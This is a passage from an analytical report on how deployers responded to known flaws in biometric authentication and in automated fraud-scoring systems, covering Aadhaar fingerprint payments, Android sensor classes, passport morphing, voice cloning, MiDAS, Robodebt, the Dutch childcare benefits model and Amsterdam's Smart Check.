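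Customers generally bore the losses. Indians reported losing about 86 billion rupees to online financial fraud of all kinds between 2021 and October 2023. By the committee's figures, the national reporting system froze about 10% of that money and returned 0.05% to victims. Some banks may have paid refunds outside the system, so the recovery rate could be higher. Even so, the organizations that chose the scanners paid for very little of the harm, and, as one would expect, the flaw stayed open for a long time. The label for fingerprint payments is *ignored* until 2023 and *restricted* afterward. Deployers acted because the thefts had grown too large for police and parliament to overlook. Saraf and Partners' *RBI Publishes Directions for Due Diligence of Aadhaar Enabled Payment System* (2025), a law firm's summary, likewise attributes the central bank's rules to reports of fraud.

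### Phones: privileges that depend on a test

Google and Apple each kept a biometric phone lock after people showed publicly that a copy of the owner's face or fingerprint could open it. In 2011, people found that Google's new face unlock would open for a photograph of the owner. Apple began selling the iPhone 5s, its first phone with a fingerprint reader, on September 20, 2013, and within two days the Chaos Computer Club showed that a copied fingerprint could unlock it.

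At first, Google's published rules for other manufacturers emphasized convenience. For the 2015 version of its Android phone operating system, Google strongly recommended that a fingerprint sensor reject the phone's owner no more than 10% of the time and unlock the phone in under a second, according to Biometric Update's *Google updates Android 6.0 requirements for fingerprint sensors*.

Google then changed how it measured the security of biometric sensors. Engineers had traditionally judged a sensor by how often it accepted a random stranger and how often it rejected its owner. SecureIDNews' *Biometrics in Android P operating system graded on new measures of security* reports that Google's security team considered these rates inadequate because neither measures how well a sensor resists someone who is trying to break in. The team added a *spoof acceptance rate*, the share of attempts with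 a fake that the sensor accepts, and an *imposter acceptance rate* for people who mimic the owner, for example by imitating a voice.

In 2018 Google began using these measurements to decide what a phone's biometric sensor could do. A sensor that accepted more than 7% of such attacks counted as weak, according to Biometric Update's *Android P to require 7 percent FAR standard for authentication*. A weak sensor could not authorize payments. It could still unlock a phone, but the phone had to warn its owner of the risk and ask for a PIN or a strong biometric after four idle hours. Google later split weak sensors into two classes, with the dividing line at 20%, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Biometrics* and the related compatibility rules.

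| Class | Fakes accepted in testing | Can unlock the phone | Can confirm identity to apps | Can release the keys that protect payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (strong) | up to 7% | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 (weak) | up to 20% | yes | yes | no |
| 1 (convenience) | more than 20% | yes | no | no |

This is probably the clearest example of *restricted* in the history of biometrics. Although no law required it, Google set a numerical limit, tied it to the attack people worried about, and withheld the riskiest use from sensors that failed. By 2025 manufacturers needed an independent laboratory to measure how often their sensors accepted fakes, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication vs AI threats*.

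The specialists quoted in Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* thought that a sensor should accept only about 1% of fakes, rather than 7%, to be called strong. If a thief's tries were independent, five of them would have a 30% chance of success against a sensor that only just met the 7% limit, since 1 − 0.93⁵ ≈ 0.30. With a 1% limit, the chance would be about 5%. Real tries aren't independent, because a poor fake that fails once will probably fail again, so the actual chances are probably lower.

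Google could impose the rule fairly easily because every phone already had a PIN. Android treats biometrics as a convenient second tier below PINs and passwords, so an owner whose phone has a weak sensor loses a few seconds when paying. The same flaw was much harder to fix in India, where fingerprint payments had no such fallback and a strict limit would have cut some villagers off from their money.

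Google also had its own reasons to act. Banks and shops would not have kept building payment apps for Android if a photograph could unlock its phones. The owner of a stolen phone would have suffered first, but some of the damage would have reached Google through these partners.

### One passport for two people

Passport offices had no such partners pressing them. *The Magic Passport* (Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, 2014), a paper from the University of Bologna, showed how a single altered photograph could let two people use the same passport. In its scenario, a wanted criminal who hopes to travel abroad asks a friend with no criminal record to apply for a passport with a picture that blends both their faces. If an official accepts the picture as the friend's, the state issues a genuine passport that the criminal can use too.

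The University of Bologna's *Face morphing* explains that for this to work, the blended face has to look enough like the applicant to convince a human official and match both people closely enough to pass the software check at the border. The software turned out to be easier to fool than the official. Face recognition programs have to recognize people despite aging, haircuts and bad lighting, so their matching is loose enough to accept a face halfway between two people.

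The flaw also undermined the move from searching crowds to checking passports, which had seemed sensible after the airport trials of 2002. A passport check is no more reliable than the photograph in the passport, and many countries let applicants supply their own.

A Dutch research project on detecting blended face images, described in University of Twente's *Face morphing*, ran from July 2018 to June 2024. In *Morph Creation and Vulnerability of Face Recognition Systems to Morphing*, Ferrara and Franco (2022) still found automatic systems very sensitive to such images eight years after the original warning. By then, fraudsters in Europe had used them to obtain real passports, according to Science Norway's *Manipulated photos enable two people to use the same passport*. The article includes an example made in a free phone app.

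The remedy is to photograph applicants at the passport office, so that nobody can alter the picture beforehand. This requires only ordinary cameras and no scientific advance, and Sweden was already doing it when the Bologna paper appeared. Germany stopped accepting printed photographs on May 1, 2025, 11 years after the flaw became public. It now requires digital ones, taken at the office or sent through a secure channel by an approved photographer.

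The label for Germany is *ignored* until 2025 and *restricted* since. It took a government rule to change the practice, after a delay about as long as India's with fake fingers. Unlike India, Germany didn't have thousands of victims complaining to the police, because a shared passport harms the public in general, by letting criminals travel freely, rather than any particular person. Passport offices don't have to pay for that harm. University of Reading's *The Morphing Attack* points out that the accomplice can deny everything, and a successful fraud leaves a valid document and an uneventful border crossing.

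### Voices on the telephone

Voice started with the worst reputation of the four biometrics. The Indian committee of 2009 reproduced error rates from American and other tests in which voice systems wrongly accepted 2% to 5% of strangers and wrongly rejected 5% to 10% of genuine users. The corresponding rates for fingerprints were 1% and 0.1%. Banks adopted voice anyway because customers were already calling them and often forgot their passwords.

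In May 2017 the BBC reporter Dan Simmons asked his non-identical twin, Joe, to try to get into Dan's account at HSBC, a British bank that had introduced voice identification the year before. The system rejected Joe's voice seven times and accepted it on the eighth attempt. Joe could then see balances and recent transactions but could not withdraw money. Letting him keep trying after seven failures was harder to excuse than the false match, since few attackers are a customer's twin.

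By 2023 an attacker could use voice-cloning software instead of a twin. In February the journalist Joseph Cox used ElevenLabs software to clone his own voice and get into his bank account, as Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account* reported. Some banks had been telling customers that a voice was as secure as a fingerprint. The following month a journalist in Australia did the same with his account at Centrelink, the agency that pays welfare benefits. Both men also needed a few personal details, but such details are often for sale after data breaches, and the voice check was supposed to protect customers in that situation.

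Banks had been warned about voice authentication. In February 2024 the American banking trade association's magazine reported that voice had acquired a reputation as one of the most vulnerable forms of biometric authentication (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). In July 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told an audience at the Federal Reserve that AI had defeated voice checks and that banks faced a "significant impending fraud crisis," according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Says AI Has ‘Defeated’ Bank Voice ID Protections*. OpenAI sells voice software, but by then few people disputed his point.

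Voice identification stayed in use despite the warnings. Scamicide's *Banks Are Wrong* (2026), a consumer blog post from February, complained that many banks still offered it and called it safe. A month later, Shearman's *When Voice Is No Longer Proof* (2026) described such systems as widely deployed in finance and public services. Some banks may have dropped voice identification quietly, since they have little reason to announce that they have abandoned a security feature. More commonly, banks seem to have kept the voice check but stopped relying on it alone. According to American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better*, bankers acknowledged the threat from cloned voices and were working on additional verification.

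It is unclear how much money criminals have stolen by using cloned voices to pass voice checks on accounts. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that synthetic-voice attacks on financial institutions rose about twentyfold in 2024 and that voice fraud in banking rose by about 30% in 2025. Its main example is a finance worker who transferred $25 million after a call from a fake chief financial officer. That call fooled a person rather than a voice-identification system, so a bank that abolished voice passwords would still be exposed to such fraud. Figures for "voice fraud" that combine the two can overstate the losses from voice logins, or understate them if banks attribute every loss to deceived staff.

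The same article reports that about one banking call in 750 raised a suspicion of fraud, which helps explain the banks' reluctance. If a bank tightened its voice check to catch more clones, and this turned away an extra 1% of honest callers, seven or eight more honest callers would need a human agent for every suspicious call. Adding a one-time code for risky transactions is cheaper, and customers who only want to hear a balance can still use the voice check.

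Voice identification therefore counts as *ignored* from 2017 to 2023, and after that as *restricted* at banks that added a second check. Banks in Britain and the United States usually have to refund a customer when a thief gets into their account, so they had more reason to act than India's payment agents did. That may be why they started adding checks within a couple of years of the cloning tests, without waiting for a new law.

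Mexican banks had relied mainly on fingerprints to identify customers at the counter. On July 1, 2026, the country's National Banking and Securities Commission changed its rules to add face recognition to the fingerprint check, according to the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that promotes alternatives to passwords. A thief with a copied fingerprint would then also need to pass the face check, but customers with worn fingerprints would have to pass a second check that could reject them.

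## Fraud scoring in cards, benefits and tax, 1992 to 2020

In September 1992, HNC Software introduced Falcon, a program that estimates the probability of fraud each time a shop asks a bank to approve a card payment. By the 2010s, welfare and tax agencies in several countries were also using software to look for fraud. Both banks and agencies raised many false alarms. These usually delayed bank customers by a few minutes, but some people on benefits lost their wages, tax refunds or savings.

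### Card payments

Horan (2014) recalls in *Evolution of Fraud Analytics* that criminals in the early 1990s were making counterfeit cards that defeated the physical security features. Falcon, a fraud-detection system, instead analyzed how cards were used. It compared each payment with the cardholder's usual purchases and with recent patterns of fraud, according to a company announcement reposted on the Cypherpunks mailing list (1993). It used a neural network, a program that learns from past examples instead of following rules written by people.

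The program produces only a score. The bank must choose a threshold above which it will block a payment or have somebody look at it. Suppose that stopping a fraudulent payment saves the bank *L*, that stopping an honest one costs it *c* in phone calls and annoyance, and that the software puts the probability of fraud at *p*. The bank gains by stopping the payment when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *c*.

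If *L* is $500 and *c* is $10, the bank should stop any payment with more than about a 2% chance of being fraudulent. Among payments that score at that threshold, 50 are honest for every fraudulent one. A bank with a well-calibrated program may therefore raise many false alarms on purpose, even before allowing for how rare fraud is among card payments.

Banks track the false positive ratio, the number of honest customers flagged for each real fraud. The business school Drexel LeBow reports that an improved version of Falcon cut this ratio by 11% at one large American debit card issuer and raised the value of fraud detected in real time by 18%. False alarms fell by 35% to 50% at shops the cardholder used often. These figures are relative, so they don't show how many honest customers the banks were still stopping.

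FICO, which now owns Falcon, says in its *Infographic* that fraud losses on American credit cards fell from 18 cents per $100 spent in 1992 to about 5 cents in 2012 (converted from basis points). FICO has an interest in advertising that decline because it sells the software, and other security measures must have contributed, but banks evidently found Falcon worth buying. Falcon now covers more than 4 billion cards, according to FICO's *Fraud Prevention*.

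The errors were tolerable because a customer could usually fix a blocked payment with a phone call. The bank also bore much of the cost of both kinds of error, because it typically refunded customers for fraud it missed and lost business when it blocked legitimate payments. FICO's *Explainable AI in Fraud Detection* describes how the bank's analysts used the scores, which came with reasons, to decide which payments to act on. Card scoring counts as *restricted*, although most of its decisions were not high-stakes.

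A benefits agency could use the same formula with a very different *c*. If the agency counts only its own costs, and wrongly accused people pay without appealing, *c* can be negative because the agency makes money from false alarms.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began developing new software with private contractors in 2011, and wanted it to decide as many parts of a claim as possible without staff, according to the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The result was the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which cost $47 million. From October 2013 the agency used it to make findings of fraud. Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020) and the court records show how a mismatch between two databases became a debt:

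1. The software compared employers' records with claimants' records and flagged discrepancies.
2. It sent a questionnaire to the claimant's electronic mailbox on the benefits website and allowed 10 days for a reply. People who no longer claimed benefits had little reason to look there.
3. If nobody replied, the agency's rules required a finding of fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same result.
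4. The agency sent a letter announcing the finding. After a 30-day appeal period, it began taking money from wages and tax refunds.

The agency later acknowledged that in most cases no employee had ever looked at the file. Michigan's penalty for fraud could reach four times the disputed amount, so a small discrepancy could lead to a large debt.

Many of the discrepancies came from the way the agency calculated weekly wages. Employers reported wages by the quarter, while people claimed benefits by the week, and the agency spread the wages evenly over the quarter. If someone earned $1,000 a week for six weeks, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other seven, the agency would spread the $6,000 over all 13 weeks. That comes to about $460 a week, so the person would seem to have hidden earnings in every week of unemployment. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this use of averages.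 A fault in importing data also often left the system without information it needed, according to records described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*.

The state reviewed its fraud findings after Sander Levin, a member of Congress from Michigan, pressed it to. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases between October 2013 and August 2015, and that the state had re-examined 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%. The number of people wrongly accused is usually put at about 40,000.

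In a second batch of cases, in which employees had taken part, the agency had still reversed 47.5% of the findings it had checked by May 2017, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Averaged wages were the reason for 72% of those reversals. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the agency applied the same rules even in cases that the software had not decided alone, and those rules treated an unanswered questionnaire as fraud. Having an employee involved might therefore make little difference, since the employee had to follow the rules that caused the errors.

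It is unclear how early the agency knew about the problem. Appeals waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to a graph in a state audit covered by FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). Managers could hardly have missed the problem by then. Yet Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (2015) reports that state officials were still saying in August 2015 that MiDAS saved money and rooted out fraud. The agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings that month, four months after the peak in appeals and 22 months after the launch. It had probably known for longer than four months, because a backlog of 26,000 takes time to build up.

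MiDAS's automatic fraud findings are classed as *withdrawn after harm*. This case is weaker evidence that deployers ignore known flaws, because the documents don't show that anyone warned the agency before the launch. The software stayed in use with staff making the fraud decisions, which counts as *restricted*. In 2021 a critic told lawmakers that MiDAS was the biggest barrier to getting benefits in the state, Bridge Michigan reported.

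The state was slow to pay for the harm. By August 2017 it was refunding $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). But it fought claims for damages. Michigan Public (2022) reported that Dana Nessel called the agency's conduct an "egregious act" when she ran for attorney general in 2018, then took the state's appeal to the Michigan Supreme Court after she was elected. The court had already limited the suit to people from whom the state first took money on or after March 9, 2015. In July 2022 it ruled that they could seek damages, and that October the state agreed to pay $20 million. A judge approved the settlement in January 2024, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). The settlement covered about 3,000 people, fewer than one in ten of those wrongly accused.

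### Robodebt

Australia used similar arithmetic on far more people, and officials there had a written warning before they started. Since 2001 Centrelink, the benefits agency run by the Department of Human Services, had compared the income people reported with what their employers told the tax office. If the figures differed and the person couldn't explain why, staff asked the employer or bank for the person's pay in each fortnight.

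In November 2014 the department had mismatches for 260,000 people for a single year but only enough staff to check about 30,000, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). Officials proposed to stop asking employers, spread each person's annual income evenly over the year, and demand repayment unless the person could disprove the result. One manager expected the savings to approach A$1 billion over four years.

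But the law based benefits on each fortnight's earnings. Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops working and claims benefits for 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100.

- Actual income while on benefits: $0, so there was no overpayment.
- Averaged income: $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 a fortnight.
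- Apparent overpayment: ($1,000 − $100) × 0.5 = $450 a fortnight.
- Debt over 13 fortnights: $5,850.

The student owes nothing, but has to find old payslips to prove it. Deanna Amato, who brought the case that ended the scheme, had worked full time and then switched to casual work when she began studying. Her lawyers, Browne and Brumby-Rendell (2020), explain in *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case* that averaging overstated her income while she was on benefits almost fourfold. Centrelink claimed she owed $3,215.38. It had written to an old address, so she hadn't heard of the debt when it took her tax refund. After she sued, Centrelink obtained her payslips and found it had overpaid her by $1.48. Further calculations suggested it had underpaid her by about $480.

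Averaging gives the right answer only if someone earns the same amount every fortnight, and hardly anyone on benefits did. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford, who analyzed government data for the later inquiry, writes on Austaxpolicy that among people with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments and about 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit had a stable income through the year.

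Officials at a second department, Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, saw the problem quickly. One of them asked for advice on October 31, 2014, and a week later a policy adviser replied that averaging "does not accord with legislation" and that the resulting debts could be wrong. On November 12 a Social Services official wrote to colleagues, "We will now take this off the table." On December 18 a department lawyer also advised that such debts might not be consistent with the law. For a while it looked as though the normal process would stop the system because of this flaw.

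But the department told nobody at Human Services before Christmas. In late December a new minister, Scott Morrison, asked Human Services for ways to protect the welfare system against fraud, and its officials revived the proposal. In a February 2015 paper, they told ministers that the law would need to change. The version prepared for cabinet in March said no new law was needed and didn't mention averaging. A cabinet committee approved it on March 25, and Centrelink began using the system around July.

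The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded in 2026 that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the proposal. It cleared Morrison and three others of corrupt conduct. The Commission made its findings on the balance of probabilities. It did not refer anyone for prosecution because it did not have enough admissible evidence.

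The government paused the system in January 2017 after public criticism. The system resumed after the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, reported that April that it complied with the law. The Ombudsman had relied on information from officials who had reason to protect the scheme. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, concluded that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. It also concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme in early 2017.

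A tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous cases, but the government kept using it. When Madeleine Masterton sued in February 2019, Centrelink recalculated her debt until it reached zero, then argued that the court had nothing left to decide. Amato's lawyers filed a second case, and on November 19, 2019, two weeks before the hearing, news broke that the department would stop raising debts from averaged income alone. The government conceded that Amato's debt was unlawful, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019).

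The scheme started about eight months after the first written warning, and its use ended five years and 12 days after that warning. Its label is therefore *ignored* until November 2019 and *withdrawn after harm* from then on. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Australia's prime minister, Albanese, quoted the Royal Commission's description of the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal." The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including that agencies publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that outside experts could examine them.

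In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the class action judge, Beach (2026), wrote that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million. The government promised to repay what it had collected and cancel the rest. A settlement in 2021 added A$112 million. The Royal Commission then released documents that allowed the claimants to argue that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, plus up to A$73.5 million in costs. The agreement, which Beach approved on June 23, 2026, also covers people with a psychiatric illness caused by the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to that death.

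Most people will receive A$1,000 or A$1,750 if they choose a fixed payment. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, those payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, with payments for claims that need individual assessment starting in mid-2028. The government eventually bore a large share of the cost. Refunds and settlements come to about A$1.4 billion, while the whole budget package that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years. But most of the compensation is arriving more than a decade after ministers approved the scheme, too late to have influenced their decision.

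### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax office also pays childcare benefits. About 583,000 households received them when the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated the office. From 2013 the office used a risk classification model to score applications by how likely they were to contain mistakes. The model included a self-learning algorithm, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), and it used the applicant's nationality as a factor. A civil servant then checked the applications with high scores.

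Officials used the model to select which parents to check, but decided themselves whom to accuse of fraud. They wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents and ordered them to repay thousands of euros, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Better software alone would not have prevented this. A 2024 parliamentary inquiry blamed politicians, officials and the press for a harsh campaign against fraud, and warned that the same could happen again.

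The model did affect which parents those officials checked. NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022) reported that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analyzed applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that the office was up to twice as likely to select parents of foreign descent for checks as parents of Dutch descent. According to DutchReview's *Dutch tax authorities specifically targeted low-income individuals for fraud*, 82.3% of the 1,000 applications with the highest risk scores came from households with incomes below €20,000. The office also kept secret blacklists of suspected fraudsters, some of them listed on unsubstantiated grounds, and being on a list raised a parent's score, according to the AI Incident Database.

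The tax office started using the model without assessing the risks to human rights, according to DutchNews (2021), so nobody can say what a proper assessment would have led it to do. The first clear point at which it should have changed course was in 2014, when it was supposed to delete its records of second nationalities. In May 2018 it still held them for more than 1.4 million people, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). After an investigation, the data protection authority called the processing of this information unlawful and discriminatory in July 2020. The tax office stopped using the model, apparently that same month, after a critical report by the consultancy KPMG.

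The gap is therefore about six years, measured from a missed legal deadline rather than from a warning about the model itself. The label is *ignored*, followed by *withdrawn after harm*. DutchNews (2022) reported that the data protection authority fined the finance ministry €2.75 million in 2021 over the benefits affair and €3.7 million in 2022 over the blacklist. Both fines moved money between parts of the state, so they were unlikely to have much deterrent effect.

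In 2014, the Dutch government introduced a separate system, SyRI (System Risk Indication), to combine data from different agencies and look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. Privacy groups, the country's largest trade union federation and several citizens sued. On February 5, 2020, the Hague District Court ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*). It found that the government's interest in detecting fraud did not justify the intrusion (ESCR-Net, *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor Mensenrechten et al. v. Netherlands*, 2020), and ordered the government to stop using the system.

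SyRI fits the four labels badly. *Withdrawn after harm* is the closest if a violation of privacy counts as harm, but the court ruled on privacy and did not measure how many people SyRI had wrongly flagged. The system had been available for about six years and ended only after campaigners sued, so the case is better evidence that human rights law works than that the natural brake does. The ruling did not end risk scoring in Dutch cities. Rotterdam was running its own fraud model at the time, and Amsterdam later tried to build one.

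### Learned models and fixed rules

Falcon and the Dutch childcare model were machine-learning systems trained on past cases. Michigan's fraud findings came from rules people had written, and Robodebt was mostly division, so it is "AI" only in a loose sense. The Dutch government kept SyRI's risk model secret, so outsiders could not establish how it worked.

The type of software hardly matters to someone with a false debt, but it affects how easily people can find the flaw. The adviser in Australia needed a week and no test data to find the flaw in Robodebt's averaging, because anyone who knew the law could see it. Finding that the Dutch tax office treated parents of foreign descent differently took an analysis of applications from two years. If an unsolved flaw were enough to hold a system back, Robodebt should have been one of the easiest to stop.

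Robodebt may have gone ahead partly because officials are warier of a neural network than of simple arithmetic, and Centrelink had been matching the same tax data for years. But wariness of machine learning didn't stop the Dutch tax office, and banks adopted a neural network in 1992 without causing anything similar. The banks paid for many of their own false alarms, and their customers could take their business elsewhere. Benefit claimants had no other agency to go to and had to prove their innocence to the one taking their money.

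## Fraud scoring after the scandals, 2020 to 2026

In 2021 the Dutch government resigned over false fraud accusations against parents on childcare benefits. MiDAS and Robodebt had already led to lawsuits, so any agency that scored benefit claims could see how badly scoring might go wrong. Rotterdam was already using a scoring model and Amsterdam was building one. Within about two years, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was using one too.

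### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of investigations, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

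The designers chose an "explainable boosting machine," a type of model that lets people see how each input affects the score. They trained it on about 3,400 past investigations and gave it 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits. They left out nationality, gender and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postal codes. Applications scoring above 0.56 would go to an investigator.

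The city's data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, opposed it. In March 2022 the council asked the city to stop, arguing that the scoring was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city dropped some variables in response but continued the project.

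It then ran the model on about 11 months of real applications and had experts reinvestigate the ones the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. None of the agencies in the earlier scandals seems to have done this. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that took part in the joint investigation, obtained the results. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

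Whether a model counts as biased depends on the measure. Lighthouse published these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags in the group | 39.6% | 33.3% |

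On the first three measures, the model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. If two groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, an imperfect model can't treat them equally on every measure. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

To reduce the bias, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants whose files had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to those with Western nationalities and less to the others. They did the reverse among applicants whose files had been fine. The gap between nationalities nearly vanished, although the gap between parents and people without children grew on one measure. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city said in *Researchworthiness*,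 an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, that the model judged applications better than staff did and treated most groups more equally.

The live pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications in the spring and summer of 2023. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than theirs. The model was also biased again, in the opposite direction. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than foreign ones.

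Lighthouse's explanation for the extra flags is that the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose that 7% is close to the true share and that the scores were accurate for a sample split half and half. A score of 0.56 then means odds of 56 to 44 in the training sample, but in the real population the odds are

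(56 ÷ 44) × (7 ÷ 93) ≈ 0.096,

or a chance of about 9%. Roughly ten of every eleven people at the threshold would have had nothing to find. The city could have fixed that by raising the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

The city's own account is more favorable to the model. According to the project record on openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that Smart Check appeared to beat the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The accounts may differ partly because there was no proper comparison, since the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot. But even by the city's account, nobody could rule out discrimination, and the city had made ruling it out a condition of continuing.

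The project team wanted about 12 more months to refine the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot in late November 2023. He later told the city council that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias," and that other parties would have been right to criticize him. The council backed him in April 2024. The city estimated that the project had cost about €535,000. In 2025 Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser who had worked on it, said "We're not going to do that anymore" about using AI to judge welfare applicants.

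Smart Check clearly counts as *delayed*, though its pilot wrongly flagged real applicants. It is some of the better evidence for the natural brake, because no court or regulator forced the city to act. But the officials had the childcare scandal in mind throughout, and the alderman expected to be blamed. A city without such a scandal behind it would probably not have examined the system so closely.

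After stopping the project, the city went straight back to relying on caseworkers, although its own tests had shown that they were biased too, mostly against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision." The city promised a report on human bias in the process but has postponed it several times.

### Rotterdam's model

From 2017, Rotterdam used a model built with the consultancy Accenture to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk, and it investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people a year. Lighthouse Reports found that the model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Some investigations involved home visits, and small errors led to benefit cuts or large repayment demands.

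The city's own evaluation showed that the model was only 50% better at finding fraud than picking people at random. If 100 random checks would have found 10 cases, 100 checks chosen by the model would have found 15. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the performance data for the reporters, called the model "essentially random guessing." That is a little harsh, but a 50% improvement was a weak reason to search someone's home. The programmers had also written a script to test whether the model singled out people by gender, age or district, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it.

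In April 2021 the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, warned in *gekleurde technologie* ("colored technology") that the model could produce biased results, for instance by using low literacy as a stand-in for origin, and that the city had done too little to prevent this. The office also found that the city didn't evaluate whether its algorithms worked better than older methods. The city replied that the model only estimated the risk of fraud and did not detect it, according to ministers' answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2021), the lower house of the Dutch parliament.

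Rotterdam suspended the model within months. The city had hoped to build a better one, but it could not rule out bias and gave up, according to the Algorithm Register's *Re-examining benefit recipients*. The entry gives February 2022 as the official end date. The city also says in the entry that the algorithm did not process age or health status, which appears to conflict with the inputs that the reporters found in the 2020 version.

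Reporters asked dozens of cities for similar systems, but only Rotterdam handed over the model itself, in late 2022. The city had already suspended the model, so press exposure of its inner workings can't have caused the suspension. The auditors deserve most of the credit for that. The model counts as *ignored* for its weak accuracy until 2021 and as *withdrawn after harm* from then on, because the city had by then investigated thousands of people based on its scores.

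Much of the city government didn't learn the lesson. Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico’s AI deel 2* describes a follow-up audit in which the same office found more than 60 possibly risky algorithms, while the city's public register listed eight as high-risk. The office's director called internal oversight weak.

The research institute TNO found that the fraud program used by Nissewaard, a smaller Dutch municipality, gave different results when it received the same input twice. Anyone with access to the program could have checked for this basic flaw before it scored any residents. Nissewaard stopped using the program in 2021, according to further answers from the Tweede Kamer.

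### Britain's model for benefit advances

New claimants of Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people on low incomes, wait about five weeks for their first payment and can ask for an advance. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses machine learning to estimate the chance that a request is fraudulent. An employee reviews the high-risk requests and decides whether to pay.

The department had tested the model for fairness several times since at least July 2023, according to Novara Media's *How Labour Is Using Biased AI to Determine Benefit Claims*. The public learned the results only in late 2024, when the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained a February 2024 analysis under freedom of information law. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that the department had found statistically significant disparities by age,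 disability, marital status and nationality. The department had not analyzed race or sex, and it concluded that there were no "immediate concerns" about unfair treatment. It blacked out the details, so readers couldn't tell which age groups or nationalities fared worse.

Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which scrutinizes government spending, was less satisfied. It concluded that DWP "has not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning," according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. DWP promised to publish its analyses.

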